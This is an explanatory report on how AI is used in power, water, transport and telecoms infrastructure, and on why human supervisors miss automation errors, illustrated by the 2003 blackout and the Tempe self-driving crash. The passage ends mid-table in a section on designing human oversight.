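# Security risks of AI in critical infrastructure: weak human oversight, poisoned training data and unpredictable behaviour

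## Where AI is used in power, water, transport and telecommunications

Critical infrastructure means the equipment and organisations that supply a society with electricity, water, transport and communications. Computers run much of it. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, circuit breakers and railway signals, as distinct from the information technology (IT) that handles email, billing and other office work. Operators have long used statistical models alongside OT, and are now adding AI components, meaning learned models or software built on them. These components forecast demand, look for failing equipment, answer engineers' questions and, less often, adjust the equipment directly.

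Such a component can fail, or an attacker can use it against its owner, through three weaknesses. The people who supervise it may not notice when it is wrong. Its training data may be corrupt, either by accident or through tampering. It may also behave in ways that testing never revealed, because conditions in service differ from those in the tests. The amount of harm depends largely on how close the component is to the physical equipment.

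### Control loops and the layers above them

Almost all automated infrastructure consists of control loops, many thousands of them, which repeatedly measure a physical process and act on it. In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the depth of the water, and a controller compares the reading with a target, say four metres. If the water is low, the controller starts a pump. The pump is the actuator in this loop, meaning the part that acts on the physical process. The next reading shows the new depth, and the cycle repeats.

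The depth of water in the tank changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the floor area. If the pump delivers 50 cubic metres an hour, the town draws 30, and the floor measures 100 square metres, the water rises 20 centimetres an hour. If the sensor jams at 3.6 metres while the pump is running, the reading never reaches the target, so the pump never stops. If the rim is at five metres, the tank overflows seven hours later. The controller has no fault, but it is calculating from a wrong reading, and a faulty AI component would also supply wrong readings.

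The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs a short program and sets its outputs many times a second. A water company may have hundreds of them across a region. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects their readings, displays them in a control room and sends operators' commands back to the PLCs. Databases called historians store the readings and supply much of the training data for AI components.

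Hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system, a separate, simple control system that brings the process to a safe state when some limit is crossed. For the tank, a basic version would be a float switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump regardless of the main controller's commands. This protection depends on sharing as little as possible with the ordinary controls, since a float switch that took its reading from the jammed sensor would be useless.

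Engineers commonly arrange all this in layers according to the Purdue model, which grew out of work at Purdue University in the 1990s. The physical devices are at the bottom and the business network is at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries in all, assigns uses of AI to each layer:

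| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Mainly a source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
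| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, systems that manage a whole site | Predictions of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of OT and IT data together |

CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how widely AI is used at each level. Operators do not always choose where AI is used. Equipment vendors have begun to build AI, including models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency, into their devices, so a utility can acquire an AI component by replacing a worn-out controller. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work.

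### Advice to a person, or action without one

Suppose the water company adds a model that predicts how much water the town will use tomorrow. In advisory use, the prediction appears on a screen, and an operator reads it and decides when to run the pump. In closed-loop use, the model is part of the control loop. Its prediction feeds straight into the pump schedule, and no person approves each start and stop.

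Dutch drinking-water companies adopted closed-loop control early. Martijn Bakker and colleagues reported in 2013, in *Better water quality and higher energy efficiency by using model predictive flow control at water supply systems*, that about half of the supply systems in the Netherlands used it. A forecasting model keeps relearning the pattern of demand from recent measurements, and control software sets the flow of water to match. These models are small and statistical, much simpler than modern neural networks, but they learn from data and were already helping to control water supplies more than a decade ago.

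A system installed to give advice can later be given direct control. Google's data centres, which are not a utility but do rely on industrial pumps and chillers, are a well-documented example. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had a model recommend cooling settings, which operators vetted and carried out. The operators found this took too much effort, and such work can seem unnecessary when a model is usually right. By 2018 the system was acting directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how various actions would affect energy use, and sent the best one that met its safety constraints to the local control system, which checked the instruction before carrying it out.

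### Four kinds of AI component

An AI component's inputs and outputs are a better guide to its risks than the technique it uses. Grouped by inputs and outputs, most of the AI in infrastructure falls into four kinds.

Forecasting systems use past measurements, weather and the calendar to predict future values. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two of these systems. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Each covers the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast is the average of seven models, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. The forecasts are advisory, and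 staff see them in a web tool that they use to identify and analyse problems in the market. A bad forecast does not itself switch anything, but people who rely on it to schedule reserves can still leave the grid short.

Anomaly detectors take in live readings or images and put out a score or an alarm. Much of the inspection and maintenance work that utilities describe uses them. Walton (2026) noted in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone footage of vegetation, which can bring down power lines. In August 2025 ERCOT was developing a detector for pricing anomalies in its real-time market. The market relies on software that works out how much each power station should produce, and most of the anomalies came from erroneous data fed into that software. The existing checks, a set of fixed rules, could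 leave some problems undetected for more than six months. Early results suggested that a learned detector would find causes faster.

Optimisers and learned controllers take the current state of a system and a goal, and output a setting or an action. The Google cooling system is one example. Another, in transport, is Google's Project Green Light, which was in use at 70 junctions in a dozen cities by October 2023. It models traffic through a junction from the movements of phones running Google Maps and recommends changes to the timing of the lights. City engineers decide whether to make the changes, so this use is advisory, and the human review is unusually slow and deliberate.

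Control by machine-learning models remains mostly a research subject in the power industry. ERCOT lists frequency control and restoration after blackouts among the possible uses of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, but not among the tools it has deployed. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded US research body, has tested a more modest use in a competition described in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). Entrants used data from the Irish power system to train models for unit commitment, the problem of choosing which power stations to start and when. Conventional software solves this problem well but slowly. A model trained on many similar days might find the answer faster, which would let planners run many more scenarios. Because these are studies on paper, a wrong answer would only waste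 time.

Language-model assistants and agents are the newest kind. Both take in text, often with data and documents attached. Assistants respond with text, while agents can also carry out a series of actions with software tools. At the same webinar, EPRI showed a control-room assistant called aLLarMa. A grid disturbance can set off a large number of alarms at once, and an operator can ask aLLarMa in plain English which ones concern voltage or which keep switching on and off. It answers with a table and a written explanation. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and states that guardrails built into the design "eliminate hallucinations". This is a strong claim, because although the separation may well keep the figures in the table exact, a language model still writes the explanation, and a recent update added basic suggested actions. CISA is much more cautious about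 language models in general, saying they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can fabricate plausible answers.

EPRI's other tool, Raphson, creates a group of AI agents to carry out planning studies. An engineer sets the objective, approves a scope of work and reviews the results. The agents configure the simulations, fix simple problems and write the report. One agent specialises in protection relays, the devices that trip a circuit breaker when they sense a fault. It runs short-circuit simulations and can update the relays' settings in the study. Raphson has no live connection to a substation in this design, but its errors could still reach physical equipment. If a reviewing engineer passes a wrong setting and it is loaded into a relay, it may stay there for years until a fault exposes it.

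Telecommunications companies have been more willing to let AI agents act. In early 2025 Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent for Deutsche Telekom's mobile network, built on Google's Gemini models. The companies described it as able to monitor the radio network, detect performance problems and carry out corrective actions, which makes it closed-loop by design. The announcement is weaker evidence than an operating record would be, and it leaves unclear how many of those actions still need an engineer's approval. Mistakes are also easier to correct in a mobile network than in a power station, because most of the equipment is controlled by software and engineers can reverse many changes within minutes.

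### How far adoption has gone

Energy utilities are well past the experimental stage with AI for some tasks. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand and 53% have predictive maintenance and asset monitoring tools. T&D World's *Deloitte* reports on an April 2026 survey of executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities, in which the most mature applications were asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. Planning and system design were at an earlier stage.

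The water industry is far behind in adopting AI. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, calls AI adoption "almost nonexistent". *Water Utilities Aren't Just Adopting AI*, from the equipment maker Xylem, cites a Bluefield Research count of 107 AI initiatives led by water utilities in 2025, but that count spans five regions of the world, and the United States alone has around 50,000 community water systems. Much of the activity is also small in scale. For example, Water Finance & Management (2026) reported a $150,000 research grant to develop and test AI tools at WSSC Water, a utility in Maryland.

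All these percentages deserve some suspicion, for a start because nobody agrees on what to count. The definition of AI in the CISA guidance covers any system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", and the authors place some safety instrumented systems under AI that does not learn. ERCOT counts linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, as machine learning. On definitions this wide, a utility that has forecast demand since the 1980s has been using AI all along. The word "using" stretches too. In a survey reported in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function. (Nozomi sells OT security products and co-sponsored the survey.)

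Regulators may provide better data. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, along with their AI policies, within 60 days, as Walton reported. Unlike a percentage, an inventory would show which systems only inform people and which ones act.

None of the survey figures above separates closed-loop from advisory use, so the evidence that closed-loop use is rare comes from analysts and operators. *Market Insight*, from the research firm Verdantix, finds adoption accelerating in forecasting, asset intelligence and system planning but limited in real-time autonomous control, which it attributes to security, regulatory and operational risks. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, summarises a private roundtable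 of about 70 executives and engineers from American and European utilities, technology companies and system operators. They agreed that the near-term opportunity lies in helping engineers and operators work faster, not in replacing them. An EPRI presentation, *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025), rated maturity and adoption in the energy industry as generally low. These sources agree with one another and with ERCOT's account of its own tools, but they mostly cover electricity, and the Dutch waterworks are a reason not to extend the conclusion to every sector.

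Operators are cautious partly for practical reasons. ERCOT attributes its slow adoption of AI partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done. It also cites incomplete and scattered data, a shortage of suitably trained staff, and security standards that limit its use of cloud computing. PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, set out its early lessons in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and expected the benefits to take time. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A utility that cannot do this has a good reason not to let the system control equipment such as pumps.

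Autonomous AI is rare in these sectors in 2026 but may not be by 2030, because there is pressure towards more autonomy. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. S&P Global reports from a 2026 survey that utilities and oil and gas companies have invested in autonomous, agentic AI more rapidly than other industries, despite mixed results from their existing projects.

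### Safety, security and physical harm

OT engineers distinguish between safety and security. CISA uses "safety" to mean functional safety, which is the protection of people and property from the physical process, and "security" to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. A payroll system needs a great deal of security but hardly any safety. A dam needs both, and a security breach there can cause a safety failure. For example, an intruder who alters a water level reading could cause a flood downstream.

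A safety failure needs no intruder, of course. Silt on the sensor can put the same wrong number into the controller as a forged reading. Operators still have to treat accidental failure and deliberate subversion differently, because silt does not choose its moment. It is unlikely to foul the main sensor and the float switch on the same night, and a back-up designed for independent faults copes with it well. An attacker may wait for the hottest afternoon of the year and go after the back-up too. The same division runs through all three weaknesses of AI components, most plainly in training data, which a broken meter can corrupt as thoroughly as a saboteur. (Attackers also use AI tools to break into infrastructure from outside, which is a different problem from the failure or subversion of AI within it.)

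People also accept chatbots' mistakes without checking in offices, and models learn from bad data in every industry, but these weaknesses can do more harm in infrastructure. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares a model that fails at a bank, where a customer might get an unneeded fraud alert, with an AI-enabled control system that fails at a utility, where "the power might go out and pipes run dry". Physical damage is also harder to reverse than a mistaken alert. A replacement for a large burnt-out transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

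Operators also have little time to react. The tank took seven hours to flood after the fault, long enough for somebody to walk past and see the water near the rim, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand from one second to the next. CISA warns that where AI influences control directly, problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Switching off an AI system, the usual remedy when software malfunctions, is safe only if something else can take over at once, since a town goes on drawing water while the engineers investigate. The backup is either conventional automation or a person who still remembers how to run the plant by hand. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI gradually to displace human labour in these systems, which would leave fewer people able to take over.

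## Why human supervisors miss the errors of automated systems

Operators that use AI generally rely on a person to catch its mistakes, either by reviewing its advice or by watching a closed-loop system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Both methods work only if the person notices the error, understands it, and still has the time and skill to correct it. Psychologists and engineers were studying whether people can do this long before machine learning reached control rooms, mainly with autopilots, alarm systems and process controllers. Much of their evidence applies to AI because the supervisor's job changes little when a learned model replaces a conventional program.

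### The ironies of automation

Engineers have known about the basic problem for more than forty years. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. In her account, the designer sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that are too hard to automate, however badly they fit together. The two main ones are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

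People are bad at monitoring. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep proper watch for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

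Even an alert operator cannot check a computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, because the company installed it to make certain decisions faster than a person can and to take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge called monitoring such decisions "an impossible task".

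Taking over from an automated system is harder still. Manual skills fade without practice, and operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it. Yet they usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves people with a job that only someone already controlling the process could do. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

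Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In the example of the town water tank, the pump delivers 50 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 30. If a pipe begins to leak, the controller keeps the water near four metres by running the pump for longer, so the level on the operator's screen looks normal. The pump used to run 60% of the time, but as the leak grows it runs 80%, then 90%. The level begins to fall only when the pump is running non-stop and the leak passes 20 cubic metres an hour, which is two-thirds of the town's demand. Somebody who started and stopped the pump by hand would probably notice the leak much sooner.

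Bainbridge argues from other people's experiments and does not measure how often operators fail. The argument was still relevant enough in 2012 for Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues to review three fields of technology, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, to see how well engineers had dealt with the ironies. Experimenters have also quantified several steps of the argument.

### Automation bias

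Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid despite contrary evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. For example, if a control-room assistant leaves a voltage alarm out of its summary, the operator may never look at the full list. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or even though other instruments contradict it.

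Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students each spent just over an hour at a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned this group that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

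On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41%, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Even so, the students with the aid scored higher overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it did not. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits, but whether the aid is worth having depends on how serious each error is. If all 100 events matter equally, it is worth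 having. If an error on one of the 12 would flood a town, it may not be. The average score does not measure how serious the errors are.

Excessive trust explains these results poorly. Skitka's students estimated that the aid gave notice of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it over instruments they knew to be accurate. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish an account based on overtrust from one in which people use the aid as a mental shortcut and stop looking for themselves. The students' behaviour fits the second account better. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, objected to the term "over-reliance" on similar grounds. Several mechanisms can lead a person to miss what the computer missed, and the usual responses, training and new procedures, address only some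 of them.

Students doing an unfamiliar task poorly represent professional operators, who know their equipment far better. The aid was also wrong much more often than a working utility would tolerate. This high error rate may make the experiment underestimate how often operators miss errors, because people have more reason to stop checking a system that has been right for months than one that fails several times an hour.

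### Loss of situational awareness: the 2003 blackout

Situational awareness means knowing what state a system is in, what that state implies and what is likely to happen next. Operators build it by working with the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who waits for the automation to report anything unusual has much less of this knowledge, and may assume that no report means all is well.

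On August 14, 2003, operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy missed the failure of their alarm software before a blackout that hit an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003). The software was a conventional program, not AI. The final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the failure almost minute by minute.

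FirstEnergy's grid was already weaker than usual that afternoon because a generating unit called Eastlake 5 had shut down at 13:31. The utility did not check whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or power station. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm software stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it and overflowed the program's buffers. From then on the control room received no alarms, and the operators did not know it. Engineers can set up an alarm system to warn of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

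The control room had several chances to find out that its alarms had stopped working. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a high-voltage line that had tripped and come back five minutes earlier, and FirstEnergy had no record of it. At 14:36 a technician at a remote site called to report a dead terminal. The server that ran the alarm program failed at 14:41, and its work, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who began restarting the main server but did not tell the operators. When the server came back at 15:08, its diagnostics looked normal, and the IT staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but nobody asked the control room whether they worked.

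Most of the control system kept collecting accurate data throughout. The operators' displays had slowed, at times taking 59 seconds to refresh a screen instead of one to three. The operators could still have followed the grid by searching through these displays, but they did not know they needed to. Several charts on the control-room wall drew flat lines, and there is no indication that anyone noticed. When neighbouring organisations and FirstEnergy's own field staff phoned to report trouble, the operators discounted this accurate information because it conflicted with their outdated picture of the grid.

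Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines went out of service after touching trees. The operators "took no action", according to the task force, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm system. ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid* gives a slightly earlier time, 15:41, when the control room lights flickered. By then it was too late, and FirstEnergy lost one more line, Sammis-Star, which overloaded lines in adjacent areas and set off the cascade. The blackout began a few minutes after 16:00, and some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

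The alarm failure was one of several causes. FirstEnergy had not trimmed the trees, as EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* also noted, and it did not routinely study what would happen if it lost another line. The regional coordinator, MISO, had trouble with its own monitoring software and could not fully identify FirstEnergy's condition until 16:04. But the operators would have found it easier to act on any of the earlier warnings if they had known that their alarms had failed. An AI anomaly detector can put people in the same position, because a screen that shows only alarms looks the same whether the detector has crashed or has found nothing wrong.

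### Alarm overload

Operators can also miss a fault because they have too many alarms. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people more than help them. CISA lists alarm errors among the risks of AI in operational technology because they can cause needless shutdowns, add to operators' mental load and distract them, leading to further mistakes.

When real faults are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a detector checks a pump once a minute. It wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings (its false-positive rate), catches 95% of real faults (its sensitivity), and the pump has one real fault a month. A month of 30 days has 43,200 minutes, so:

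- False alarms per month: 43,200 × 0.001 ≈ 43
- Real alarms per month: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.95 ÷ (43.2 + 0.95) ≈ 2%

An operator who ignored every alarm from this detector would be right 98% of the time. That gives operators a strong reason to ignore its alarms, which defeats the detector's purpose.

Even a detector that caught every fault would raise the share of real alarms only from 2.2% to 2.3%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more, because that rate applies to tens of thousands of ordinary readings. Cutting it to 0.01% would leave about four false alarms a month and make 18% of all alarms real. For half of them to be real, the rate would have to fall to about one in 45,000 readings. A utility also has more than one pump, and a hundred of the original detectors would give 144 false alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and about three real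 ones.

The calculation assumes that each fault shows up in a single reading. Real faults often last longer, which gives the detector more chances to catch them, but a noisy sensor can also set off the same false alarm for hours. A designer who sees such figures may want to delay the alarm until the system is more certain, which leaves the supervisor less time to react.

### The Tempe crash

Uber made a choice of this kind for its self-driving test cars. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of them struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat had much the same job as a control-room operator watching a closed-loop system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually detailed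 about both the machine and its supervisor.

The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 miles an hour. Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The car's records show what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
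| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second hold on braking begins |
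| 0.2 | The hold ends; an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The system first detected the woman roughly 110 metres away, well over twice the distance a car at that speed needs to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never identified that she was crossing the road.

Uber had built in the one-second hold so that the system could verify a hazard or the operator could take control, but the system did not alert the operator when the hold began. Uber told investigators it had added the hold because it was concerned that false alarms could trigger unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of that second, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's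 own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

This left the operator as the main protection against a crash, and she was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the 39-mile-an-hour collision and began to steer almost at the moment of impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and called such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against complacency. Other factors were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests.

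The car had driven itself for only 19 minutes and the phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip, so the half-hour limit on vigilance does not explain her behaviour. According to the NTSB, she was not tired either. Her conduct was a personal failing, but Uber's design made it far more dangerous than it needed to be. Bainbridge had argued 35 years earlier that a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response. Uber instead relied on a person who had nothing else to do for most of the journey to respond to such failures. After the crash, it changed the design so that the car could brake hard to reduce an impact.

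### Outputs that operators cannot check

The Tempe operator could have seen the danger by looking through the windscreen, but supervisors of an AI component often have no independent way to check its output. A second gauge may expose a false water level, but there may be nothing on the screen to contradict a recommendation to start one power station rather than another, so the operator has to judge it by the reasoning behind it. CISA warns that an AI model's reasoning can be hard to understand, which makes errors harder to diagnose and recovery slower. Bainbridge thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient, but neural networks seldom do so.

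Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested advice from a neural network in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Their tool, ACAT, recommended remedies when contingency analysis found a problem. This analysis, which FirstEnergy neglected in 2003, checks whether the grid could survive the loss of any single piece of equipment. The study had only one participant, who completed seven simulated scenarios both with and without ACAT, so its results cannot show how grid operators in general would behave. ACAT was an early prototype, at level 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness.

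The participant mostly did not trust ACAT. In five of the seven scenarios he rated it below his written operating procedures on every measure of trust. He was slower with ACAT than on his first attempt without it in four scenarios and faster in three, and he reported that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem unaided. One mundane reason for his distrust was that ACAT identified equipment by number, while operators use substation names. It also recommended load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, far more readily than operators do, and he solved every scenario without shedding load.

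In one scenario, however, ACAT seems to have helped. The participant found a solution that disturbed the grid less than either of his solutions without ACAT. He took 918 seconds, against 468 on his first unaided attempt, partly because he made more checks on the recommendation. For comparison, the study's operating manual allowed 900 seconds to correct the more serious kinds of low voltage. The participant still trusted ACAT less than his procedures.

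This behaviour is almost the reverse of automation bias. The participant checked so carefully that the advice saved him no time. Bainbridge cited a 1980 experiment with a similar result, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. In a real emergency, an operator who cannot check advice quickly has to ignore it or follow it blindly. An older study that Bainbridge quoted suggests that people under pressure tend to ignore it. Its participants left most of the work to the computer when the load was light and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. Skitka's students, who had several tasks at once, did the opposite. Which error an operator makes probably depends on experience with the particular tool. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that greater transparency might not win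 trust while the recommendations clashed with normal practice.

### Loss of manual skill

Even a supervisor who catches the error may be unable to run the process without the automation. CISA warns that overreliance on AI can cost operators the skills they need to run equipment manually. Bainbridge observed that experienced operators make few adjustments when they change a process from one level to another, and it moves smoothly, while novices overcorrect and it swings above and below the target. Experts who have only watched screens for a long time can become novices again. When they take over, they may set the process swinging and then be unable to tell whether the original fault or their own correction is the cause.

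Operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose knowledge as well as dexterity. People remember best what they use often, and they forget classroom teaching about a plant unless they practise it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Operators may see this danger themselves. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

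Experiments are too short to show skills fading over years, but they can show what happens when people suddenly have to take over from automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that the more a system automates, the worse people perform when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls further. In 2014, several of the same researchers published the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it went further through four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

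They then compared the ranking by automation with the ranking by performance, on a scale from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average of +0.51), but with worse performance when the system broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Situational awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), though only five of the 11 experiments that measured it showed a loss.

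The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared systems that only supplied or analysed information with systems that also chose an action. In those experiments, the averages were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Six experiments are not many, but the result suggests that "advisory use" covers two rather different situations. When a detector shows that a pump is failing, the operator still has to work out a response. If an optimiser selects which pump to start, an operator who merely approves the choice may be less ready to act when the optimiser stops working.

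Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, so trained crews may not suffer in the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the theory on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station, and reported no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. Balfe et al. gave them some support in *Impact of Automation*, which confirmed some of the laboratory findings with expert operators using three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation. The nuclear result is a good reason not to apply the averages from student experiments directly to a control room. But FirstEnergy's professional grid operators still took about an hour and a half to suspect that their alarms had stopped.

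## How to make human oversight effective

Putting a person in charge of an automated system does little good unless that person can understand it, check it, override it and stop it in time to prevent harm. FirstEnergy had operators on duty throughout the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, and Uber had one in the driver's seat when its car crashed in Tempe. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

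Before switching on an AI component, a utility therefore has to decide which actions the component may take alone and which need approval, who can override or stop it, and what that person sees.

### Approval, monitoring and authority

With approval, often called "human in the loop", the AI component proposes an action and a person must agree before it is carried out. With monitoring, or "human on the loop", the component acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or take over. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) treats this as the crucial distinction in overseeing AI in infrastructure.

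If the person overseeing a system is not paying attention, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that only needs monitoring carries on. Doing nothing is safe if the proposal was to restart a repaired pump, but not if it was to disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. Approval also takes far more work than monitoring. Google's cooling system chose an action every five minutes, or 288 a day. Someone who spent two minutes checking each one would need more than nine hours a day, and would probably soon start approving actions without reading them.

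Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure, and human monitoring for steady operation and predictive maintenance. They allow fully automatic action where people are too slow. In a crisis, they want people to set the goals, safety limits and rules within which the AI works. One utility may use all these arrangements at once and switch between them.

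The water company with the AI pump scheduler could let it start and stop pumps while the water in the tank is between 3 and 4.5 metres deep, and require approval for any plan that would take the level outside that range. The operator on shift could return the pumps to the ordinary controller without asking a manager, and only that operator could switch the scheduler back on. If the scheduler came built into a vendor's equipment, the company would need its contract to grant these powers. CISA advises utilities to specify when they can disable AI features and to keep that control themselves.

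*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of equipment suppliers and other specialists hosted by the International Society of Automation, bases the choice on how much damage the controlled system could do:

| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI, such as a language model | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as safety-related nuclear controls | May guide the operator, who decides | May act alone |
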